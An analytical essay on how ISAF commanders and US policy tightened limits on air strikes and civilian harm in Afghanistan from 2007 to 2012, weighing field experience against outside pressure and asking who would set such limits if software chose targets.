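# How Military Practitioners Tightened Limits on Force in Afghanistan and in US Civilian Harm Policy, and Who Would Do So if Machines Chose Targets

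## The law of war, rules of engagement and tactical directives

The law of war, also known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, sets the minimum that armed forces owe to civilians. Armed forces sometimes set themselves stricter limits. Between 2007 and 2012, commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan until 2014, repeatedly revised their limits on air strikes and other force, mostly tightening them, and went further than the law required. In 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a department-wide plan to reduce civilian harm. A common explanation credits these changes to officers who had seen in the field how civilian deaths hurt their own campaign. This explanation matters more now that armed forces use software to help pick targets. If the limits came from soldiers' experience, new ones might have to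 come from somewhere else once machines chose the targets.

### What the law requires of an attack

The usual wording of the rules comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A house becomes a military objective when its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. A farmhouse can therefore become a lawful target when gunmen fire from its roof, and it may stop being one when they leave.

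The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule depends on what the attacker could expect, a strike that kills ten people whom nobody could have known about may still comply with it. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and two honest commanders can disagree about whether a strike on the same house would be proportionate.

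Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians before and during a strike. The attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, and give a warning unless circumstances rule it out. These duties depend largely on what is "feasible". *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Grynkewich, Burks and colleagues, 2024), an article by four US Air Force officers, notes that lawyers dispute the word's exact meaning and that the Department of Defense takes it to mean practical under the circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2020), describes the prohibition on disproportionate attacks as absolute, regardless of what is feasible.

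According to the ICRC, civilian harm can be lawful, but only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes from the practice of states that proportionality is customary law both in wars between states and in wars between governments and armed groups. It therefore matters little that the United States never ratified the Protocol, or that the Protocol covers wars between states while most lawyers class the war in Afghanistan after 2002 as one between governments and armed groups.

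### The orders on top of the law

A treaty term like "excessive" gives a lieutenant under fire little practical guidance. Drawing on his time as a military lawyer and later as an ICRC delegate to the US and Canadian forces, Carswell observes in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that treaty law does not translate easily into working orders. Armed forces translate it in layers.

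Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. Lawyers help write them, but commanders are responsible for them because law is only one consideration, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the handbook for US Army lawyers. A government may also withhold a weapon or put a target off limits to influence world opinion, avoid escalation, or respect the host country's law.

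The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide by officers from four countries, explains that a commander may tighten the rules of engagement that come from above but may not exceed them. In the US system, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules, and a subordinate who tightens rules that the secretary approved must report it up the chain. That requirement is easy to meet, so restrictions can accumulate as the rules pass down. When General David Petraeus took over ISAF in 2010, he found that some commanders below him had been adding their own limits, and he stopped allowing it, as he and Christopher Kolenda recalled in an article reprinted in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*.

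Under US rules, limits on force for the mission never reduce a commander's right and duty to defend the unit, although the commander may limit how individual soldiers defend themselves. The US handbook states that the distinction between defending a unit and pursuing its mission is not always clear. Much of the later dispute over Afghanistan concerned that distinction.

A tactical directive is a commander's written guidance on how to use force within the rules of engagement. It can prohibit actions outright, but unlike a numbered list of permissions, it also has room for the commander's reasons. In ISAF's July 2009 directive, for example, General Stanley McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation on a complex battlefield, and that he expected his troops to understand his intent and act on it.

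Before a planned strike, staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out the US method in five levels. Analysts first validate the target and make an initial assessment. They then consider the target's size, consider the choice of weapon, refine the assessment, and, at the fifth level, estimate casualties using population density tables. Separate tables give the radius of each weapon's effects, and a no-strike list identifies places that forces must not attack. McChrystal signed the instruction as director of the Joint Staff, four months before he took command of ISAF. US forces still use the method, and an August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes the same worksheets and radius tables.

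The estimate can look more exact than it is. The 2009 instruction allowed analysts to use imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Imagery that old can't show who was inside a building the night before a strike. The method's five levels also suit a strike that planners have days to prepare far better than one that a patrol requests by radio.

The last layer is who has to approve. Cole and colleagues describe how a senior commander can "retain" a rule, so that subordinates need that commander's approval to use it, either case by case or for a set period or area. Expected casualties can also determine the level of approval. US commands used to set a non-combatant cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths that limited which strikes a field commander could approve alone. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that the Pentagon has since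 eliminated these values. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, regretted the loss. She told Defense Daily that setting such a number forces a conversation about what level of civilian casualties is acceptable before a campaign starts. Moving approval up a level does not formally prohibit anything, but it adds minutes and gives the decision to someone who knows more about the campaign and less about what the patrol is facing.

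### Restraint rules, and a strike that is lawful but forbidden

A restraint rule is any limit on force stricter than the law of war requires. It can appear in any of the layers above. For example, Cole and colleagues write that a commander may prohibit any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, or any attack likely to kill children or more than a stated number of people, or may order troops to disable a target rather than destroy it. They add that such limits normally apply to force used for the mission and not to self-defence.

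An invented case shows the difference between the law and a restraint rule. A patrol of twelve soldiers comes under machine-gun fire from the roof of a walled farmhouse. The burst misses, and the patrol takes cover behind a ridge, where the gun cannot hit it, while the two gunmen stay on the roof. A jet overhead carries nothing smaller than a 500-pound bomb, and the patrol leader asks the pilot to drop it. The patrol leader has watched the house since morning and thinks that one or two civilians may be inside.

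Cole and colleagues provide a model checklist for an attack, and the request easily meets most of its conditions. The gunmen are fighters, and their use of the roof has made the house a military objective. The house is not on a no-strike list. No other target offers the same advantage at less risk, no lighter weapon will do the job, and a warning would let the gunmen escape. The remaining condition is proportionality, which depends on whether one or two possible deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a machine-gun team that has just fired on the patrol and will probably fire on another. Lawyers could differ, but suppose this commander's lawyer concludes that the deaths would not be excessive and the strike is therefore lawful.

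A tactical directive might add that aircraft may bomb a home only to protect troops who have no other way out of danger. This patrol has a way out and has already taken it, so the directive forbids the strike, the gunmen go home, and whoever is in the farmhouse lives. If instead a wounded soldier were lying in the open under fire, and the patrol had no other way of reaching him, the same directive would allow the bomb. How well the rule protects civilians therefore depends on how well a young officer can judge, in a few seconds and with incomplete information, whether his patrol could have pulled back.

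The border between law and restraint is unsettled. The duty of precaution may already have required the patrol leader to wait or leave, in which case the directive added nothing. Muhammedally (2021), an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, argues in the essay *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?* that many practices critics dismiss as going beyond the law are ways of obeying it in difficult surroundings. One of her examples is deciding when to shoot. US rules allow troops to fire on sight at members of a force that the government has declared hostile. In Afghanistan and Iraq, Muhammedally writes, the US military relied instead on signs of hostile intent, because troops had mistaken farmers digging irrigation ditches for fighters. The law did not oblige soldiers to hold fire until a real insurgent made a threatening move. But the principle of distinction requires them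 to tell insurgents from farmers, and where nobody wears a uniform, waiting for such a move may be the only reliable way to do that.

Grynkewich and colleagues take the opposite view for a practical reason. They urge the Department of Defense to keep describing its extra protections as policy, because what governments say and do can become legally binding. The line between law and policy also shifts over time. Until 2023 the department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumes a person to be a civilian. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the revised text instructs decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This uncertainty matters less in the Afghan case, because a near-ban on bombing houses is stricter than what most readings of the law require.

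### The war in Afghanistan

ISAF operated from 2001 to 2014 in support of the Afghan government, against the Taliban and other insurgents. The United States also ran a separate counterterrorism mission, Operation Enduring Freedom, with its own chain of command for much of the war, so an ISAF order did not automatically bind every American unit in the country. By 2009 ISAF's strategy was counterinsurgency, which treats the population's cooperation as decisive. Legal proportionality weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, but a counterinsurgent also counts those deaths as a military loss, because relatives of the dead may help the other side. Yet the way ISAF fought made such deaths likely. It had few troops for the size of the country, and small units patrolled from scattered outposts in mountains and farmland, often far from artillery or reinforcements. When they met a stronger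 enemy, close air support (air strikes called in to help ground troops near the enemy) was often the quickest source of heavy firepower, and much of the fighting took place around villages. According to figures that Petraeus and Kolenda cite, international military operations killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, or 39 percent of all civilian deaths that year.

### A claim in two parts

According to the common explanation, people with field experience produced the Afghan restraint rules, and no one would produce such rules if machines made the targeting decisions. These people are practitioners, meaning anyone who plans, commands, carries out or analyses military operations from inside the force.

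A commander's signature on a tactical directive is little evidence that the military tightened limits on its own initiative, because only a commander can issue one, whether he is acting on experience or under pressure from a president. At least one limit clearly came from outside the force. After an air strike killed ten civilians in February 2013, President Hamid Karzai barred Afghan troops from requesting such strikes in residential areas, and the ISAF commander accepted the ban. To judge where the earlier orders came from, we have to read their texts and dates alongside the record of who was pressing for change.

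Other evidence bears on whether there was a lesson to learn at all. Casualty records show what a headquarters could have known and whether deaths fell after an order. Statistical studies of insurgent violence and surveys of Afghans help test whether killing civilians strengthened the insurgency, as the commanders believed. Soldiers' testimony complicates the claim that field experience taught the lesson, because the men and women on patrol had more of that experience than anyone, and many of them objected to the restrictions. Later campaigns and official audits can show whether the lesson lasted after the officers who had learned it moved on.

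The prediction is harder to test because there is no known campaign in which machines made all the targeting decisions. The nearest evidence is proposals for systems that adjust their own limits, and the record in 2026 of AI-assisted targeting, in which software gathers data and proposes or ranks targets while people approve the strikes. The prediction also depends on the historical claim, but less than it first appears to. If presidents, aid organisations and reporters forced the changes in Afghanistan, they would still be there when machines chose the targets, but they would need someone inside the force to find out what a strike had done and turn their complaint into an order. If officers made the changes alone, it is unclear whether they had to be the ones choosing the targets, or whether people who only reviewed the results could have learned the same thing.

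## What the Afghanistan directives ordered, 2007 to 2012

ISAF's commanders classified their tactical directives and published only parts of them, so outsiders can't compare the full texts. From July 2009, the published parts run to a page or more in each general's own words. The best source for 2007 and 2008 is a second-hand account, the US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), which Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis of US Joint Forces Command wrote after research trips to Afghanistan. Before releasing it, the Pentagon blacked out most of its discussion of individual directives. Type Investigations (2013) printed several of those passages from a copy that The Nation had obtained. The passages are good evidence of the order in which the limits changed and of roughly what each change was. But they paraphrase the directives, in which a single word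 can determine whether a pilot may drop a bomb.

### McNeill and McKiernan, 2007 and 2008

General Dan McNeill issued the first tactical directive on 28 June 2007. He told troops not to enter homes uninvited, to use a "soft knock" (calling the occupants out before going in) where possible, and to explain any exception to ISAF headquarters. Troops who wanted to bomb or shell a place before assaulting it had to treat the bombardment as a planned strike, which required prior approval and a formal collateral damage estimate.

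McNeill's third limit covered air strikes and indirect fire (mortars and artillery) against compounds, the walled homesteads where many rural Afghans live. As Type Investigations quotes the study, troops could use these weapons only if they were taking fire from the compound or faced an imminent threat from it, and only if the ground commander had no other option to "protect the force and accomplish the mission". Retreat didn't count as another option under this wording, because a patrol that retreats may protect itself but gives up its mission. McNeill also told troops to prefer small arms where they could.

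His reasons came from counterinsurgency. He wrote that ISAF was winning its battles but had to "defeat the insurgent's strategy" by gaining the trust of Afghans, and that harming civilians or their property made the force less effective. Many people associate this argument with General Stanley McChrystal, who made it two years later.

General David McKiernan replaced the directive on 2 September 2008. He kept most of it, but troops could no longer use air strikes and indirect fire to accomplish the mission, only to protect the force when there was no other way. He also told troops to acknowledge civilian casualties and property damage at every level from the village to the national government. US Central Command, which oversaw American forces in the region, issued a parallel directive the same month. *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties* (Garamone, 2008), an article for the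 Pentagon's press service, reports McKiernan's estimate that 90 percent of his directive re-emphasised existing procedures. That may be a fair measure of the text, but removing the mission as a ground for strikes mattered more to a patrol facing a compound than everything he kept.

McKiernan issued another directive in December 2008, which Trend's wire report *NATO troops ordered to do more to avoid civilian casualties* (2009) dates to 30 December. Afghan forces had to lead every search of a home or mosque unless there was "clear and identified danger" from the building. In September he had asked for Afghan searchers only where possible. Operations by ISAF alone were to be "the exception", and troops had to repeat their warning signals and make them unambiguous. NATO presented the directive as a key step in avoiding civilian casualties and said its guiding principle was respect for Afghans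 on and off the battlefield.

### McChrystal's directive of July 2009

McChrystal took command in mid-June 2009. About a week later, a coalition official said McChrystal would order troops to break away from militants hiding among villagers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009). McChrystal issued the directive at the start of July, and NATO published an unclassified version on 6 July.

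In the version the ICRC reprints, McChrystal begins by writing that ISAF would win by separating insurgents from the people, regardless of how many Taliban it killed. Troops could therefore win a firefight by destroying a house and still be losing the campaign, which he described as "winning tactical victories - but suffering strategic defeats". He called civilian harm a legal and moral issue, but above all an "overarching operational issue". He admitted that restraint would put his troops at risk, but argued that an alienated population would put them at far greater risk. The directive contains no evidence for this causal claim.

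Leaders at every level had to scrutinise and limit close air support against residential compounds and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. Troops could use air-delivered weapons or indirect fire against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". ISAF removed those conditions from the published text for security reasons, presumably so that insurgents could not exploit them.

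According to the study, as Type Investigations quotes it, units had to look for every tactical alternative, "including withdrawal", before considering an air strike on a compound. They could consider one only in self-defence, when they were receiving effective fire and had no other way to save the lives of coalition forces. After every air strike or use of indirect fire, whatever the target, they had to carry out a battle damage assessment to check what they had hit.

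The published text also includes a note on self-defence, which allows commanders to protect their troops' lives where "no other options" can effectively counter the threat. ISAF withheld the list of options. The note therefore permits a strike on a home as a last resort. In practice, the limit depended partly on the troops' nationality. According to the US Department of Defense study, American troops could rely on their own standing rules, which define an imminent threat more broadly than ISAF's did. When troops faced hostile intent but no immediate danger, Americans could treat the use of force as self-defence, while other troops had to follow ISAF's rules for offensive action and confirm that there were no collateral damage concerns. After a strike near Kunduz in September 2009, ISAF redefined "troops in contact", the term for a unit in a firefight, to stop units from stretching the self-defence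 criteria.

McChrystal also tightened the rule on searches. Afghan forces should "always" be the ones to enter an Afghan house, with the support of local authorities, and the released text does not include McKiernan's exception for dangerous buildings. ISAF troops could enter or fire on a mosque or other religious or historical site only in self-defence. Units may not have been able to follow the search rule, so the text is very weak evidence of who actually entered houses, though it is good evidence of what McChrystal wanted. The Washington Times (2009) reported that month that Helmand, a focus of the American surge and nearly as large as West Virginia, had only 650 Afghan troops.

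Officials told the Pentagon's press service that the 2009 directive was no departure from past practice (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). Sewall and Lewis, who could read the classified versions, also found it similar in many respects to its predecessors. They thought the biggest driver of change may have been the emphasis McChrystal placed on it in daily briefings and on visits to units. He told them in an interview that "directives only get you so far" and that a commander then has to hammer the point constantly. If they are right, comparing the wording of the 2008 and 2009 directives will understate how much changed for the troops.

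### Night raids

McChrystal dealt with night raids separately, in a directive that ISAF (2010) released in part on 5 March 2010. It covered any offensive operation between dusk and dawn in which troops entered a building or compound. Troops had to explore all other feasible options first. Afghan forces had to take part in every raid, be the first people the occupants saw and heard, and do most of the searching, with women searching women. The directive also required notifying Afghan government representatives beforehand. If troops took or damaged property, they had to record it, leave receipts and explain how to claim compensation.

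McChrystal restricted night raids for a different reason than air strikes. He wrote that, according to ISAF's data, the raids reduced the potential for civilian casualties, and that few Afghans had ever experienced one. He restricted them anyway because nearly every Afghan he talked to called them the "single greatest irritant". A headquarters that looked only at casualty figures would have had no reason to limit the raids and might have decided to conduct more.

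General John Allen, the second commander after him, revised the order in a directive that ISAF (2011) released on 1 December 2011. It made the procedure for night raids stricter but apparently made the raids easier to justify. Troops had to begin with a soft knock and an Afghan calling out in the right language, and the ground commander had to seek authorisation before forcing an entry. They also had to notify the provincial governor in advance, keep dogs out of living quarters unless there was a clear military reason, and give the household written notice of anyone they detained. But the released text omits the earlier demand to try everything else first. Allen asked only that darkness or timing offer some benefit over a daytime operation, and he described his intent as "relentless pressure" on insurgent leaders.

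### Petraeus and the ban on added restrictions

General David Petraeus issued his directive on 1 August 2010. In the text that ISAF (2010) published, the rule's focus shifted from residential compounds to any use of "fires", the military's word for bombs, shells and similar weapons. The commander approving a strike first had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk that civilians were present, he could not strike except under two conditions. ISAF withheld these conditions, saying only that they concerned the risk to ISAF and Afghan forces. Petraeus repeated McChrystal's note on self-defence.

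This extended the protection to civilians outside buildings. Earlier rules had concentrated on buildings, although the Kunduz strike had hit two fuel tankers with a crowd around them. Petraeus also barred troops from assuming that a structure was empty because it had been bombed or looked uninhabitable.

In the directive he wrote that subordinate commanders were "not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval". Until then, commanders at each level could add their own limits, and the US Department of Defense study gives examples. One Army brigade required an officer of major's rank or above to clear every air-delivered weapon from an operations centre. In April 2010 an air commander gave his crews five questions to consider before engaging, and some airmen found them more restrictive than McChrystal's directive. The brigade and the air commander had both stayed within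 ISAF's limits. But a patrol subject to both had to meet their conditions as well as McChrystal's, and the extra steps could take time the patrol didn't have.

Officers in the middle of the chain also had a reason to err on the strict side. A colonel can expect an investigation if his unit bombs a family, but probably not if it misses a chance to kill two gunmen. The study doesn't explain it this way, but one commander told its researchers that the directive had made his superiors too averse to risk.

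The ban therefore relaxed the rules for some units without removing any ISAF limit. Before August 2010, a patrol's rules depended on its brigade and battalion, so we can't determine them from the published directives alone. The directives should be a better guide after that date, though national governments could still impose their own limits on the troops they sent. The ban also made it harder for battalion commanders to apply what they learned about their own districts. They could still hold fire in any particular case, but they now needed approval from the general in Kabul to turn a lesson into a standing restriction on fires.

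### Allen's presumptions and the 2012 limit

Petraeus issued another version on 7 July 2011. ISAF (2011) gave that date when it released parts of Allen's replacement on 30 November, but little else about the July version is public, so calling it tighter or looser would be a guess.

Allen required his troops to presume, "until otherwise apparent", that every Afghan was a civilian, that every compound was a civilian structure, and that civilians were present wherever there was evidence of habitation. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual adopted a similar presumption only in 2023.

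Allen also set a more ambitious goal than Petraeus, who had written of reducing the loss of civilian life to "an absolute minimum". Allen's stated intent was to eliminate civilian casualties caused by ISAF. He wanted assessments on the ground after any engagement that might have killed or injured someone, unless going there would put ISAF personnel at greater risk. He expected commanders to investigate apparent breaches of the directive even when no civilian was harmed, which at least gave ISAF a way to learn from near misses.

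In June 2012 Allen again tightened the limit on air strikes against dwellings. None of the directives released up to then contains this order, and Bagshaw's *Compilation of Military Policy and Practice*, a 2017 survey for the UN's humanitarian office, ends its list of ISAF directives with November 2011. The order's place in the sequence is therefore clear, but its text cannot be compared word for word with earlier directives, as the 2009 and 2010 texts can be with each other.

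### A patrol outside a compound

An invented case shows what the changes in wording meant in practice. A patrol of ISAF and Afghan soldiers is crossing a field towards a village when someone opens fire from a walled compound 300 metres away. The soldiers drop into an irrigation ditch, which shelters them from the bullets and leads back the way they came. A jet is overhead, and nobody in the patrol knows who else is in the compound.

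In late 2008, under McKiernan, the patrol leader may call for a bomb only if he has no other way to protect his soldiers. He can no longer argue, as he could under McNeill, that he has to reach the village and the compound is in the way. He can return fire, send part of the patrol round the side, or crawl back along the ditch. But the published summaries don't show that McKiernan named retreat as an option. A leader who takes "option" to mean a different weapon might decide that rifles are useless against thick mud walls and ask for the bomb in good faith.

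McChrystal ruled out that reading in July 2009 by naming withdrawal as an alternative. The incoming fire also has to be effective, and shots that pass harmlessly over a ditch may not count. The leader can pull back, or keep watch from a distance and wait for the gunmen to come out, which is Garamone's example of how the directive should work. If mortar rounds start landing in the ditch and the ground behind it is bare, the strike may be the only way to save his soldiers' lives, and he can ask for it without knowing who is inside the compound. He must then send headquarters an assessment of what it hit, and if anyone searches the compound afterwards, Afghan soldiers should go in first.

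From August 2010 the leader, or whoever approves the strike, must first consider who is in the compound. Nobody knows, so the strike is forbidden unless one of Petraeus's two withheld conditions applies. The mortar fire might well meet one, since both concern the risk to the force, but the published text doesn't specify how great the risk must be. If instead the patrol has watched the compound since before dawn, has seen the family leave, and can establish that only the gunmen remain, the published wording allows the leader to bomb it even though he could crawl away. That looks more permissive than the 2009 rule as the study describes it.

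Petraeus may not have loosened the rule for empty compounds. The US Department of Defense study describes a unit, apparently operating under McChrystal's directive, that wanted to attack a compound insurgents had taken over. The village elders supported the plan and helped the unit call the residents to confirm that they had fled. The soldiers believed the attack would violate the directive but went ahead because they thought it served McChrystal's broader intent. According to the study, the attack complied fully with the directive's actual wording. Either the unit attacked without bombs or shells, or the classified 2009 text already had an exception for compounds known to be empty. In the second case, Petraeus did not loosen the rule.

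## Whether commanders or outside critics drove the changes

ISAF issued several of its limits on air strikes within days or weeks of a strike that killed many civilians and drew a protest from President Hamid Karzai. The timing suggests that outsiders forced the changes, but the generals justified their orders with a counterinsurgency argument that officers were already making before the strikes that caused the greatest outcry.

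### The strikes and the orders that followed

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) counts 116 Afghan civilian deaths from air strikes in 2006 and 321 in 2007. On 29 April 2007, strikes in support of US special forces killed at least 25 civilians in Herat province, and Karzai said Afghans could no longer accept such casualties. NATO strikes killed at least 25 more civilians in Helmand on 22 June, and McNeill issued his first directive six days later. Human Rights Watch writes that the US and NATO announced new tactics that July in response to public concern and Karzai's complaints. ISAF told Human Rights Watch that it had reviewed its procedures that summer and committed to investigating possible civilian casualties. McNeill had also ordered the greatest possible use of precision weapons, and commanders under fire from a house had to be satisfied that their side had made every effort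 to confirm no civilians were sheltering there.

On the night of 21 August 2008, US aircraft bombed the village of Azizabad, also in Herat, after US and Afghan troops there came under fire. Up to 20 people were sleeping in some rooms because extended families had travelled to the village for a memorial ceremony, according to *Air power in Afghanistan*, a study for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence (Perkins, 2014). The first US inquiry found that the strikes had killed five to seven civilians and 30 to 35 Taliban. Separate investigations by the UN, the Afghan government and the Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission put the civilian dead at 78 to 92, most of them women and children. The US rejected those figures for weeks, and officials suggested that the villagers were spreading Taliban propaganda (Human Rights Watch, 2009).

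Karzai's spokesman told RFE/RL the next day that Afghan demands about civilian deaths had gone unmet. The Afghan government then ordered its ministries to review the presence of foreign troops and to negotiate a possible end to air strikes on civilian targets. McKiernan issued his directive on 2 September, eleven days after the strike. Karzai visited Azizabad on 4 September and said the killings had strained his relations with the foreign forces, according to DW's *Afghan President Says NATO Ties Strained Over Civilian Killings* (2008). McKiernan did not ask for a new inquiry until 7 September, after video of the dead had come out, when he cited "emerging evidence" (Synovitz, *U.S. Wants New Probe On Herat Air-Strike Casualties*, 2008). That inquiry raised the official count to 33 and called the attack necessary and proportional.

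McKiernan therefore tightened the rule while his own side still maintained publicly that at most seven civilians had died. He may have privately doubted that number or cared more about the political damage in Kabul. Either way, the outside investigators mattered, because by the first US count the strike had gone well and there was little to correct. Perkins attributes the strike to ISAF, but Human Rights Watch places it under Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate American mission. If Human Rights Watch is right, tightening ISAF's rules makes most sense as a response to Afghan anger, since Afghans did not always tell the two missions apart.

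The next large strike broke McKiernan's rule. On 4 May 2009, Afghan police and soldiers, with American advisers and later a team of marines, fought the Taliban for hours around Granai, a village in Farah province. U.S. Central Command (2009) found that four daylight strikes by fighter jets had killed no civilians. After dark, a B-1B bomber took over and struck three times. Before the second and third strikes, the crew followed groups of people who moved like fighters into buildings, and neither the crew nor the commander on the ground could tell who else was inside. The last group was moving away from the American and Afghan troops when it entered the building. U.S. Central Command judged all the strikes lawful but concluded that the bomber's three strikes had not followed all the guidance in force.

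U.S. Central Command's investigators estimated that about 26 civilians had died and accepted that the number might be higher. The Afghan commission counted 97, including 65 children and 21 women, and Afghan government estimates went up to 140, according to Stars and Stripes (2009). Central Command gives the commission's figure as "as many as 86", which may include only the women and children. It also called the commission's work balanced and thorough, although its own estimate was less than a third as high.

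The Pulitzer Center reported that protests spread across Afghanistan and that Afghan lawmakers called for a complete ban on air strikes. Petraeus, who then headed Central Command, ordered an investigation four days after the Farah strike. On 8 June he approved its findings, including a recommendation to refine the guidance on air strikes and retrain everyone who applied it. McChrystal took command on 15 June and signed his directive on 2 July. A spokesman for US forces explained the new order by saying that "people want to see changes in behavior" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Directive on Air Strikes*, 2009). Sewall and Lewis, who interviewed the officers involved, wrote in a passage printed by Type Investigations that the strike led to the directive.

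Two months later, on 4 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in Kunduz province and got them stuck in mud. Colonel George Klein, the German commander, saw images of people moving around the tankers, and an Afghan informant assured him that they were all militants. Most were villagers who had come to siphon off the fuel. At Klein's request, US jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. He had turned down the 2,000-pound bombs the pilot suggested because he wanted to limit the damage. NATO investigators found at least 125 dead, no more than 24 of them armed, while Amnesty International put the toll at 142. Perkins calls it the deadliest air strike of the war. The strike caused outrage in Afghanistan and within NATO governments. ISAF already had a strict rule, and it responded by closing a gap in that rule, the loose definition of "troops in contact".

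Karzai's influence is easiest to see in 2012. On 6 June an air strike in Logar province killed at least 18 members of an extended family who had gathered for a wedding. NATO first said that the strike had injured two women and harmed nobody else. Villagers drove the bodies to the provincial capital in protest, and Karzai called the strike unjustifiable. On 12 June ISAF announced that Allen had ordered his forces not to bomb civilian dwellings except in self-defence, and had done so "in accordance with our understanding with Afghan President Hamid Karzai". Commanders did not credit an outsider so openly in any published directive from 2009 to 2011.

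### Officers who already held the view

Before any of these strikes, US doctrine already held that civilian deaths lose a counterinsurgency. Petraeus oversaw a new Army and Marine Corps manual in 2006 and then commanded in Iraq. The manual warned that killing five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage brings fifty more into the fight. McChrystal's background points less clearly towards restraint, since he was known for commanding special operations forces that hunted insurgent leaders.

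Christopher Kolenda gives the best account of an officer learning in the field why civilian harm matters. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) includes his recollection of July 2007, when he was directing air strikes and artillery from a ridge in eastern Afghanistan. A rocket-propelled grenade killed one of his officers, a close friend. Until then, Kolenda writes, he had thought of civilian casualties as sad but inevitable. The officer's replacement spent more time with local elders, who described dead relatives, house searches, and rivals who fed the Americans false information to settle old scores. One respected elder had supported the American presence until US forces hunted him, and he then led the local insurgency. His group stopped fighting after the unit had worked with the elders for about six months.

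Kolenda wrote this nearly nine years later, as an advocate of the policy he was describing, and one district is a small sample. But his account shows how a lesson from one valley could have reached headquarters. He says he pressed the importance of civilian harm on McChrystal before McChrystal took command, and he later drafted the general's assessment of the war. Another officer had apparently drawn a similar conclusion earlier. According to Human Rights Watch, a senior British commander asked US special forces to leave his district because small teams kept calling in air strikes to rescue themselves and civilian deaths were mounting.

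McChrystal's assessment of 30 August 2009 gives the fullest version of the reasoning. The blog post *General Stanley McChrystal's report and recommendations to President Obana on the war* (Vleeptron, 2009) reproduces the declassified text from The Washington Post. McChrystal argued that ISAF was so preoccupied with protecting its own troops that it had cut itself off from the people it was supposed to protect. The insurgents could not defeat ISAF, he wrote, "but we can defeat ourselves". He attributed his conclusions to a team of soldiers and civilians and to his "personal experience and core beliefs".

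In AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), commanders from Britain's Royal Air Force told reporters that the July directive had brought ISAF into line with strict procedures the RAF had long followed. A senior commander summed these up as "if there is doubt, there is no doubt" and said that pilots did not release the weapon when in doubt. A squadron commander showed video of a Harrier pilot aborting an attack when the bomb was already on its way to the target.

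The commanders were promoting their own service, and the resemblance doesn't prove that McChrystal's staff copied anything. The difference they described has some support, since British air force personnel told Perkins that other countries' aircraft had been ready to attack in conditions where British rules forbade it. But they also described allied pilots whose rules were stricter than Britain's. If the procedures were as old as the commanders claimed, the British example weakens the idea that only a scandal could produce such a rule. The commanders did not explain where the procedures came from, though, and British ministers and voters may have shaped them as much as British pilots did.

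Aircrews' accounts of their own conduct are the clearest sign that McChrystal himself made a difference. Captain Roy Kelley, who commanded the air wing on the carrier Eisenhower, told reporters that his squadrons now used one bomb where they would once have used five. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. air support troops learn to hold back* adds that the carrier's aircraft had dropped 66,000 pounds of bombs on their previous deployment and would probably drop only a small fraction of that on this one. Pilots had been under a restrictive order since 2008, so if their practice changed this much in 2009, McChrystal probably deserves much of the credit for repeating it.

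### Scrutiny and political leverage

Sewall (2016), in *Chasing Success*, argues that moral conviction cannot explain why the US Air Force became more careful, because airmen already believed that they were acting lawfully and ethically. The world's view of acceptable force had changed, as had the scrutiny of each bomb. After incidents in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo campaign, political and military leaders restricted air operations. The Air Force then developed better ways to avoid killing civilians, partly to protect its freedom of action and to remain presidents' preferred tool.

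Sewall's argument is persuasive about moral motives but less so about strategic ones, because officers who had always thought themselves ethical could still come to believe that their methods were losing the war. Her main evidence also comes from the 1990s and from one service, while Army and Marine generals wrote the Afghan directives. She notes that ground commanders had requested nearly every bomb the Air Force dropped in Afghanistan.

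She does give an example of how much the military depended on its critics. In June 2009, Air Force analysts who were tired of hearing air power blamed for civilian deaths released a study of those deaths. The military had not collected casualty information systematically, so they asked Human Rights Watch for its data, the best they could find, and matched 25 of the organisation's incidents with 64 US air strikes. An officer who wanted to learn from experience in 2009 would therefore have had trouble doing so without outsiders.

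Karzai had more direct leverage than any human rights group. ISAF was in Afghanistan to support his government, so when he denounced its air strikes, he undermined the mission's main justification. Petraeus later told Kolenda and colleagues that civilian casualties had threatened "the entire relationship between Karzai and the coalition". Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, also pressed commanders, saying in early 2009 that the casualties were doing "enormous harm" and that US forces had to do better, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the UN mission in Kabul, which had repeatedly appealed to both sides to reduce civilian deaths, welcomed McChrystal's rules.

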